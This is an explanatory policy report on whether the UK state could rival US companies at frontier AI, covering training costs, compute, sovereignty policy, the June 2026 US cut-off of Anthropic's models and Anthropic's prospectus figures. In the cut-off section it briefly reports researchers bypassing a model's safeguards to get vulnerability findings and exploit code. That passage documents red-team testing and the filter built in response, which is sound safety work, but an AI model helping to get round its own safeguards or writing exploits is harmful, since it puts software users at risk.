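# Whether the UK government could compete with US companies in developing artificial general intelligence

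## What it would mean for Britain to compete

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The companies nearest to building it are mostly American, and British users who want the most capable AI generally get it from them. Whether the British state could lead a programme to rival those companies depends on how they build their systems, what Britain could contribute, and above all what "compete" means.

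There is no agreed test for AGI. The phrase "most intellectual work" does not specify which work, how reliably, at what cost, or whether the comparison is with an average office worker or a specialist. A model may prove theorems that professors cannot and still misread a simple diagram. Without an agreed test, a government cannot write a contract that pays on delivery of AGI, or tell from a rival's announcement that it has lost. Testers can, however, measure how far one model is behind another. They give both the same problems and count how many months the weaker model's developer took to reach a score the leader already had. In practice, competing to build AGI therefore means competing to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

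As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and are some months behind. Google is a US company, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London.

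### How a laboratory makes a frontier model

A model of this kind is a huge set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training means finding good values for those numbers.

Researchers at a frontier lab (a company or institution that builds frontier models) begin by training many small models to learn which data, designs and settings work, then extrapolate from the results to the large model they want to build. Many of these experiments fail. Together, the experiments can use more compute than training the final model, and the price quoted for a finished model usually excludes their cost.

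The next step is the main training run. Software feeds the model trillions of tokens, fragments of text averaging about three-quarters of a word, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch, the software slightly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The run takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, which must be wired together so closely that they work as one machine, so the same number of chips spread across a dozen universities would be a poor substitute.

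The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet very good at doing jobs. Developers improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems such as programming tasks or mathematics, a grader scores the attempts, and further training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each round of training is expensive because the model has to produce many complete attempts before there is anything to score, and skilled people have to design the problems and graders.

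Inference is running the finished model to get answers or work from it. Unlike training costs, inference costs continue for as long as anyone uses the model, and they grow with the number of users.

All four stages consume compute, which DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) defines as "the processing power behind every AI breakthrough" (DSIT was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology). Engineers count it in operations, each a single addition or multiplication, or in GPU hours, one AI chip working for one hour. A common rule of thumb puts a training run at six operations per parameter per token. For a small model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of text, that gives:

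6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10²² operations

If one chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour, the run takes about 42,000 GPU hours. A thousand chips would finish it in under two days, and at an illustrative rent of $2 per GPU hour it would cost about $83,000. Training a model ten times larger on ten times as much text takes a hundred times the compute, or about 4.2 million GPU hours. That would cost about $8.3 million and occupy the same thousand chips for nearly six months. The leading companies' runs are larger still, which is why they build such large clusters.

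An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters. Anyone with enough chips can download and run it, and the developer cannot take the copies back. A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls, and customers use it over the internet, so the developer or its government can cut them off. Users of an open-weight model avoid paying for experiments, the main training run and most reinforcement learning, but they still have to pay for inference, and developers are not obliged to publish their future models.

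### Money, compute, talent and institutions

OpenAI and Anthropic have together raised $242.6 billion in venture funding, according to the House of Lords Library (2026), citing *Forbes* magazine. A minister told the Lords in June 2026 that the government was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI capabilities, £500 million of it in British AI firms and the rest through a plan for AI hardware, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The companies' funding is roughly a hundred times the government's investment, although private capital raised over several years is not directly comparable to a public budget.

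Britain's access to compute depends on who controls the machines as well as on money. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the government commissioned Matt Clifford to write, divides the country's needs into sovereign compute, which the public sector owns or allocates; domestic compute, which is in Britain but belongs to private firms; and international compute, which Britain reaches through partnerships. A data centre in Wales owned by an American company is domestic but not sovereign, which would matter in a dispute with the US government. Clifford expected sovereign compute to be the smallest portion, and one reason he gave for having any was to keep critical services running "in times of market disruption".

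Britain looks strongest on talent. Clifford counted 46,000 people who graduated from AI-relevant courses in 2022, the most in Europe. But frontier labs compete for a far smaller group, so another of his measures, Britain's share of the world's top 1,000 AI researchers, is a better guide to the talent a national programme would need. Those researchers already have employers, including American companies with offices in London.

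Institutional capacity is the hardest of the four to quantify. It is the ability to decide quickly, pay researchers close to what they could earn elsewhere, order chips before they are out of date, and keep going when ministers change. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (2026), Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, complained of "too many decisions being shunted between too many departments" and recalled that the Online Safety Act took about eight years. Her department ceased to exist three months later, in the government reorganisation of July 2026.

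### Three aims that go by the same name

Frontier parity means building models as good as the best American ones. A state would need all four inputs on the same scale as the leading companies, and would need them every year because the best models keep improving. If it matched this year's best model and then paused, it would be behind within months.

A fast follower stays a fairly steady number of months behind the leader. Each step costs it less than it cost the leader, because its researchers can copy methods that others have shown to work and skip many of the failed experiments. Its budget still has to grow as the frontier advances, or it will fall further behind.

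A fallback model is a weaker domestic model that keeps essential services going if foreign access stops. It should be judged by whether it can do jobs such as summarising patient records or maintaining a tax system's code well enough to get through a bad year, not by how close it comes to the leading model's score. If its builders start from an open-weight model, most of the cost is in running it and keeping people who know how to adapt it. Building a fallback is competing only in a loose sense, but it is what many advocates of a British model seem to want.

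Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same budget would let Britain compete, and both be right, because one means parity and the other means a fallback. The harder disagreement is over how much a lag of a few months matters. Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech to the defence institute RUSI, made points that support both sides. She argued that technology compounds, so a lead in one development brings the next. If that holds for AI, and the best models speed up the research that produces their successors, a six-month lag may grow much longer. She also observed that powerful open-source models were "rapidly following the frontier". If that continues, a follower gets most of the benefit for a fraction of the price, and the case for paying for parity weakens. The value of being a fast follower depends on the relative strength of these two effects,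 which is unsettled.

### Who would be in charge

Forms of state leadership also differ in practice by who controls the finished weights. In a state-run laboratory, a public body employs the researchers, holds the weights and answers to a minister for what it builds. Britain has no such laboratory for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute is a state body with serious technical staff, but they mainly test models made by companies.

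A state-funded company is a private firm in which the government buys a share. Sovereign AI, the £500 million fund that Kendall launched in April 2026, buys such shares. *Sovereign AI Fund* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer by the AI minister Kanishka Narayan, lists its first three direct investments: Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure; Ineffable Intelligence, whose founder David Silver was a leading scientist at DeepMind; and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. An independent committee picks the companies, and Kendall promised that it would be free of political interference. This independence is probably good for the investments, but it leaves ministers with no obvious power to set a company's research goals, or to use its models in an emergency, unless the deal provides for it.

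The state can also buy AI products and services. On 2 December 2026 ministers announced the first two contracts from a £180 million procurement scheme (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). Arondite gets £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap one AI model for another. Doubleword gets £2 million to give government access, over 18 months, to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure. Both firms keep the intellectual property they create. The Doubleword contract is close to a small-scale fallback, though the models need not be British.

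Public and private efforts can also be combined, with the state supplying the computers and a private company leading the work. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the British firm Cosine had signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and others to build a model called Lumen Sovereign on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer.

### What the government has said it wants

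The British government had announced no AGI programme of its own by early December 2026. The most direct exchange on the subject came early that year, when Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered a parliamentary question about the merits of a "Sovereign Frontier Lab". He replied that American companies provided most frontier capabilities and that the government's approach was to "ensure the UK can access the best global models". He neither promised a laboratory nor ruled one out. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out an AI package for the October Budget that included £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million more for the AI Security Institute and £60 million more for the Sovereign AI fund. The new biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, so part of a package meant to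 reduce dependence on other countries relies on American models.

Ministers do promise "sovereign AI". The term usually means AI that a country can run and control without another country's permission, though there is much disagreement about how far down the supply chain, to chips and energy, that control must extend. Ministers use it more loosely. When the Commons science committee asked for a definition and a way of measuring progress, Kendall (2025) answered that sovereign capability meant having what Britain needs to become a global leader in AI, then listed programmes. Narayan (2026) also listed programmes in reply to a similar request from the committee's chair the following April.

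Kendall was clearer in the RUSI speech, where she rejected self-sufficiency and described sovereignty as "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience in key national strategic priorities". She argued that Britain should become a "keystone" in the world's technology, a partner that others cannot do without. This would give Britain bargaining power, because an ally that needs British chip designs or safety testing would be less likely to cut Britain off. The strategy could work without a British frontier model, but only if Britain's contribution is hard to replace, and the speech gave little evidence that it would be.

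Researchers at the University of Cambridge warned of "managed dependence" in a policy brief from ai@cam, arguing that the government's partnerships with large technology companies buy access without building domestic capacity. In October 2026, the government's own science advisers were still calling for an AI sovereignty plan and feared that Britain would end up as a high-value customer, according to *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026).

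Ministers' language has hardened since Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. He gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a place at cabinet meetings, as Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* (2026) reported. "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," Narayan said in the HM Treasury announcement. *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reported that George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, believes Britain needs AI of its own because others could cut off the foreign systems it uses. This is an argument for having a fallback, and the temporary American export controls of June 2026 had already set a precedent for such a cutoff.

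## The June 2026 cut-off of American models

For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. A committee of MPs took this as proof that Britain cannot count on American AI. The episode set a precedent, but it was brief and older models kept running, which weakens it as an argument for a British frontier programme.

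### From launch to restoration

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general release. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and fixing security holes in software. A week earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order telling federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which companies would show the government powerful new AI models up to 30 days before release (Fortune, 2026).

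The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and including Anthropic's own employees, unless the company obtained a licence. The department had also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so American customers lost access too. Its older models stayed available.

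According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a report by Amazon researchers triggered the cut-off. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and induced it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code for an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the bypass look minor, but misreporting the results would be risky because others can repeat the test on a public Chinese model. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the US government earlier access to new models, and staff and compute to help test them.

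Access came back in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure got Mythos back first. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day.

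By then, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to confine its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including "global partners who need them". On 8 July, Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that the White House had cleared a public launch for the following day.

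### A letter with a doubtful legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The order applied to Britons even though Britain is not one of those countries.

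It is legally unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology is an export only if it "releases" the technology to that person. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. Mayer Brown point out that Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill to give Commerce power over remote access was still before Congress. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers and training on them. But people can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the regulations do not treat sharing such a program with a foreigner in the United States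 as an export.

An American customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. In his letter, Lutnick ended the licence requirement but did not give up the power to impose another. A court might well strike down a future order, but the June order took effect within hours, and lawsuits take much longer. Other departments did not have a chance to object either. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

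### What the Commons committee concluded

On 7 July the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (HC 62, 2026), which warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies" (quoted in Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). The report mainly criticised the government's idea of sovereignty as leverage, on which Kendall's "keystone" speech was based. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said that leverage "may not be sufficient" and that Britain risked losing access "at the whim of its partners" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*).

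The committee asked the government to define technology sovereignty and to decide how far to rely on domestic capability, trusted partners and wider groups of allies. Ministers had declined to list the capabilities they wanted, citing national security. The committee answered that this secrecy probably hid nothing from Russia or China but was "leaving UK tech companies in the dark", according to Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty*. It also wanted more specialist investment funds and better use of government contracts to help young companies grow.

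Onwurah told the Commons on 9 July that the American ban was a "watershed moment" that proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). But none of the recommendations she then listed was for a British frontier lab. The inquiry had opened in April 2025 and concentrated on health, quantum technology and space, so the cut-off came too late for the committee to investigate it in depth. HC 62 is good evidence of how alarmed MPs were and how vague the government's policy was, but it does not make a costed case for building anything.

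The government's first reactions were more favourable to sovereign capability than its earlier statements. Onwurah said that Kendall, giving evidence on 8 July, had named frontier models, chips and compute as areas where she would like sovereign capability. That went well beyond Narayan's answer earlier in the year about access to the best global models. Kendall's department ceased to exist before the end of July.

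### Whether Britain needs the newest models

The argument that the cut-off justifies a British frontier programme has three premises: Britain needs access to frontier models, the United States is an unreliable supplier, and no cheaper remedy exists. Harriet Rees, the Treasury-appointed AI "champion" for financial services, made nearly all of this argument in an interview with Seers (*UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). She said that Britain needed to build its own models and infrastructure, and that "we don't have two years here".

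The June order is poor evidence for the first premise. Fable had been on sale for three days, so no hospital or tax office could have come to depend on it. Customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that Anthropic now uses for requests that Fable's filter blocks. Most British users had to use the next-best model instead of the best one for less than three weeks.

Cybersecurity is the strongest case for the premise, because defenders need tools at least as good as the attackers'. In April Anthropic gave an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to a select group that included the American bank JPMorgan, but British banks were still waiting for it at the end of May. iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model* reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic was willing to share the model but that this had been "somewhat caught up in the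 process with the US administration". In mid-July the big British lenders still had no date for access, and the few banks in Britain that had the model were mainly British arms of American banks.

Yet the banks found a substitute. FStech's *UK banks gain access to OpenAI cybersecurity tool* reported that about a week after Bailey's complaint, OpenAI gave Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide its own model for finding security flaws, which NatWest and Santander could already use. The banks seem to have needed a very good model soon, not necessarily the best one. Losing access for years would be more serious, particularly if AI speeds up its own development, but the events of June cannot show how much more serious.

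### How unreliable American supply is

On the most favourable reading of American conduct, the cut-off was clumsy domestic security policy. Officials feared that a newly released model could help hostile states find software flaws. They acted in a hurry, Americans lost access along with everyone else, and the order was lifted within three weeks, after Anthropic improved its filter. OpenAI's limits also shut out most American companies. If the government tests models before their release, as planned in the June executive order, it should need to recall them less often.

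This reading fits the facts of June well but fits later events less well, because early government review brings its own delays. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in mid-July the administration was still dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The order in which users regained access to Mythos matters more to Britain than how long it was gone. American infrastructure operators had it by 26 June, while Anthropic was only beginning to offer it abroad in mid-July. Sudden recalls may become rarer, but Britain could still regularly have to wait behind American users.

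The June order made no exception for Britain, though if any ally could have expected one, it was Britain. Its AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos Preview and helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to its new Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).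 Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

Even so, the two countries' defence departments announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems that same week, described in Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). By 11 October the White House had dropped its request about the institute, according to a *Telegraph* report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain kept its privileged position, but the White House had been able to suspend it merely by asking. Early access for testing can warn ministers about what a model will be able to do, but it does not entitle a British bank or hospital to use the model.

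The second premise therefore holds in a limited form. The newest American models may reach Britain late or become unavailable for a few weeks. A lasting withdrawal of the older models that British organisations rely on would be far more damaging, but nothing like that happened in 2026.

### Cheaper remedies

The simplest remedy is a second supplier. This worked for the banks in the spring, when the problem was access to one company's model. It would work less well against US government restrictions, which covered both Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of June. Rees suggested building relationships with AI companies in China and France, which would spread the risk more widely, though Chinese suppliers raise security concerns. Her fellow adviser Rohit Dhawan, of Lloyds Banking Group, proposed that financial regulators supervise AI companies as "critical" suppliers to the banks. That might make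 the companies more resilient, but no British regulator can overrule an American export order.

Britain could also negotiate guaranteed access. It already has memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere. Lord Vallance, answering for the government in October 2025, said these would help to "ensure resilient access". But a company cannot guarantee access that its government could block, so only an agreement with the US government would have helped in June.

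The second Commerce letter, of 26 June, exempted named partners and their foreign staff. A standing exemption could do the same in advance for British banks, hospitals and the institute. Anthropic would need to keep serving those organisations while blocking everyone else, which should be feasible because it already supplies Mythos to a fixed list of partners. The exemption would cost the Treasury almost nothing directly.

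Britain would have to make political concessions to get guaranteed access to American AI, and the Tech Prosperity Deal gives an idea of how large they might be. Britain and the United States agreed this informal memorandum in September 2025. It covered joint AI research, common standards and the promotion of exports of AI models and data centres, and American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the deal stalled almost at once over trade disputes. Talks restarted in February 2026, but by late October the two sides had still not resolved their disputes over Britain's online safety rules and its Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Companies had meanwhile abandoned some of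 the promised investment. The United States has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes, and in August the Burnham government said it was willing to discuss Britain's. If Britain also asked for guaranteed access to AI, the Americans could seek concessions on the tax in return.

Even a signed exemption would protect Britain mainly against being cut off by accident. It would have helped in June, when officials hurriedly wrote an order that covered every foreigner. It would help much less if an American president cut Britain off on purpose, since the same president could cancel the exemption.

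The risk of a deliberate cut-off is therefore the best reason for Britain to have its own model, but it is not obviously a reason to have a frontier model. In June, a British model several months behind the leaders would probably have been worse than the American models that remained available throughout. Only a model as good as the leaders could have replaced Fable, and its makers would probably have needed American chips, which the US government can also restrict. If every American model were cut off at once, it would matter most whether a fallback model was already running on machines that Britain controlled.

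## Anthropic: what a leading American company spends

Anthropic, the company behind Fable, now spends more than $100 million a day on computing. That figure comes from the prospectus it filed in October 2026 and amended on 2 November, before its first public sale of shares. Companies write prospectuses to attract investors, but US law punishes misstatements in them, so these numbers are better evidence than earlier leaks and estimates. The third-quarter figures are unaudited.

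The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion (Ruwitch, 2026, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*). The price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). At an assumed $1.33 to the pound, the sale raised about £61 billion, or 38 times the £1.6 billion the British government is investing in sovereign AI. Some of the money probably went to existing shareholders, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided for them to sell shares in the same offering.

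### Revenue, losses and staff

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier, and its third-quarter revenue exceeded the total for the first half. The half-year figures in the table come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from two accounts of the amended prospectus, Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026).

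| $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.2 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.3 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Operating loss | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue, was small by 2026. In the second quarter Anthropic made its first operating profit, of $974 million. It then returned to a loss, which it blamed mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays on long ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charges it would have made about $1.4 billion.

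The headlines reported a much larger number, Anthropic's first-half net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Investors had bought notes that convert into shares. As the shares rose in value, so did Anthropic's obligation to the noteholders, and it had to record the increase as an expense although it paid out no cash. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reports that the same kind of charge made up $34 billion of a $42 billion loss in 2025. Treating these losses as the cost of building frontier AI would overestimate that cost several times over.

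Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised about $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it. Britain would be competing with a company that roughly covers its own costs and also has a very large reserve.

Anthropic had only 5,300 employees at the end of September, and its headcount would be easier to match than the compute available to each employee. In the third quarter, it spent on compute at an annual rate of about $7.4 million per employee, counting salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. Part of that compute serves customers, but a laboratory that hired the same people and gave them ordinary university resources would not do the same kind of work.

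### Research costs more than serving customers

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure bill for those six months was $8.9 billion, so Kahn is wrong to describe the whole $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure. The research figure presumably includes salaries too.

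Adding the operating loss to revenue gives total operating costs of about $17 billion. Research and development accounted for 57% of that and serving customers for 14%. A British laboratory with no customers could save the 14%, along with much of what Anthropic spends on sales and administration. It would still have to pay for research, which at Anthropic's first-half rate costs about £14.6 billion a year. The government's £1.6 billion, by comparison, covers more than one year.

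Josh You of the research group Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold (You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Britain matched Anthropic's compute budget this winter and then kept its own budget flat, it would have a quarter of Anthropic's budget a year later, assuming the trend continued.

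### Contracts for years of compute

Anthropic rents nearly all the machinery it uses. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. By the end of June it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Anthropic put its total commitments at about $895.4 billion in its amended prospectus, nearly all for compute and infrastructure and spread over as long as two decades. Reports on the first version of the prospectus gave lower totals, which varied with the leases and later deals they counted. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave one of the lowest, and Kahn's report went as high as $750 billion.

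At least $276.2 billion of this will go to Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion). Anthropic owes them this money even if it doesn't use the capacity, as Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. All three also own stakes in Anthropic, buy its models and sell competing ones. To rely on them less, Anthropic is leasing chips for $125.2 billion over five years in dedicated data centres that other partners will run.

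About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is uncertain, because it depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a site, or falls under contracts that allow termination. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion (about £52 billion) in the year to September 2027, and only $4.3 billion of that is conditional or terminable.

Engineers measure the largest data centres by the electrical power they draw. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The investment firm InterCapital listed deals giving Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity from Amazon, over ten years, and about 3.5 gigawatts from Google and the chip designer Broadcom between 2027 and 2031. These could total about 8.5 gigawatts, more than a quarter of Britain's average electricity demand of roughly 30 gigawatts. The present total is probably higher, because InterCapital compiled its list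 before Anthropic's public prospectus, when the company had disclosed far fewer contracts.

Anthropic signed contracts for $895 billion without needing all the money upfront. Its suppliers borrow to build data centres, and lenders agree because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. The British state is a safer tenant than a five-year-old company, so it could probably make similar deals without finding all the money at the start. However, it would have to commit to payments that outlast the government of the day. If it waited and then bought compute in a hurry, it would pay the short-term prices that pushed Anthropic into loss.

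### How long £500 million would last

One of Anthropic's contracts gives a simple price for a large block of compute. Colossus 1 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. In its own prospectus in May, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity there until May 2029, and that either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. If the whole £500 million Sovereign AI Fund went on that rent:

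£500 million × 1.33 = $665 million

$1.25 billion × 12 ÷ 365 = $41.1 million a day

$665 million ÷ $41.1 million = 16.2 days

A ten-cent change in the exchange rate either way would change the answer by only about a day. The size of the contract matters more. Anthropic has since agreed to take further capacity from SpaceX, and Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the two agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. At that rate, the fund would last six and a half days.

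This comparison shows only a difference in scale, since the fund exists to buy shares in British companies. At the illustrative price of $2 per GPU hour, the same $665 million would rent 38,000 chips for a year. That is far more than the two example training runs in the first section would need, and it might well be enough to adapt an open-weight model and run it for public services. The money would not pay for the hundreds of failed experiments and the successor model that a company needs to stay at the frontier.

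### Why customers matter

Anthropic can afford its contracts because revenue from each model helps pay for the next. It sells access to its models, mostly to businesses that pay according to use, and spends the revenue on chips to train better ones. Better models bring in more customers, and investors and suppliers finance the rest because sales are growing. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned a little over $2 for every dollar it spent on compute. That fell to about $1.72 in the third quarter, when it bought the expensive short-term capacity.

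More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Customers seem to move to better models almost as soon as they appear. A company that released nothing for a year would probably lose much of the income it would need to catch up.

Anthropic has fixed bills for years ahead, but most of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contractually committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to cover its compute commitments, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Its growth has already slowed, with quarterly revenue rising by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. If sales stalled, Anthropic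 might have to cut research to pay its compute suppliers.

A state laboratory would not have this problem, because taxpayers cannot switch to a competitor. But it would have no growing income either. If its costs quadrupled before it had anything to sell, ministers would have to find four times as much money in a Budget that also has to fund hospitals and defence. A company also learns quickly that something is wrong with a model when customers stop paying for it. Without that information, a public body can go on believing for years that its product is good.

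A British laboratory would need less compute if it had no customers. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, discusses this in *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay on how a group of countries could build a frontier laboratory, which he roughly prices at $500 billion over four years. Such a laboratory could spend its first years on research without serving a mass market. But he still guesses that it would need as much compute as one major American lab has currently scheduled, because it might have to do more research and because American labs will probably add to their plans. Anthropic's accounts broadly support his guess, because serving customers was only a small part of its costs. The saving would also shrink if the project succeeded, because somebody would have to pay for the inference once civil servants and doctors used the British model every day.

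### What the technology giants' budgets include

The amounts people usually quote in this debate are even larger. In its October 2026 report on AI capital spending, Fortune put plans for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet (Google's parent company), about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, or about $740 billion in total. Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending, multiplied by four, is about $39 billion, roughly a twentieth of that total.

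The main reason for the difference is that the four companies do much more than build frontier models. Leicht calls comparisons with their spending misleading because the companies need enough compute to provide software to billions of people. They run search engines, social networks and online shops, and three of them rent computers to other businesses, including Anthropic. When Amazon buys chips for a data centre and Anthropic rents them, the purchase appears in Amazon's capital spending and the rent in Anthropic's costs, so adding the two counts some of the same machines twice. Capital spending also covers buildings and equipment that last for years, whereas rent covers only the months of use.

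A British laboratory should therefore compare its budget with Anthropic's rather than Amazon's. The $740 billion still affects it indirectly, because those four companies are bidding for the same chips, engineers and electrical equipment. Alphabet also competes directly, since it owns Google DeepMind and can pay for its models with profits from its search engine.

### Whether AI research widens the lead

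Money might matter less if followers could keep copying the leaders cheaply. The main reason to doubt this is that AI now does part of the research. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a code editor. A researcher can ask an agent to write the software for an experiment, run it on a small model, find out why it failed and try again, and can have many agents working at once. If this produces a better model sooner, researchers can use that model to help develop the next one. A leading lab can also use its newest model for months before outsiders get it, if they ever do.

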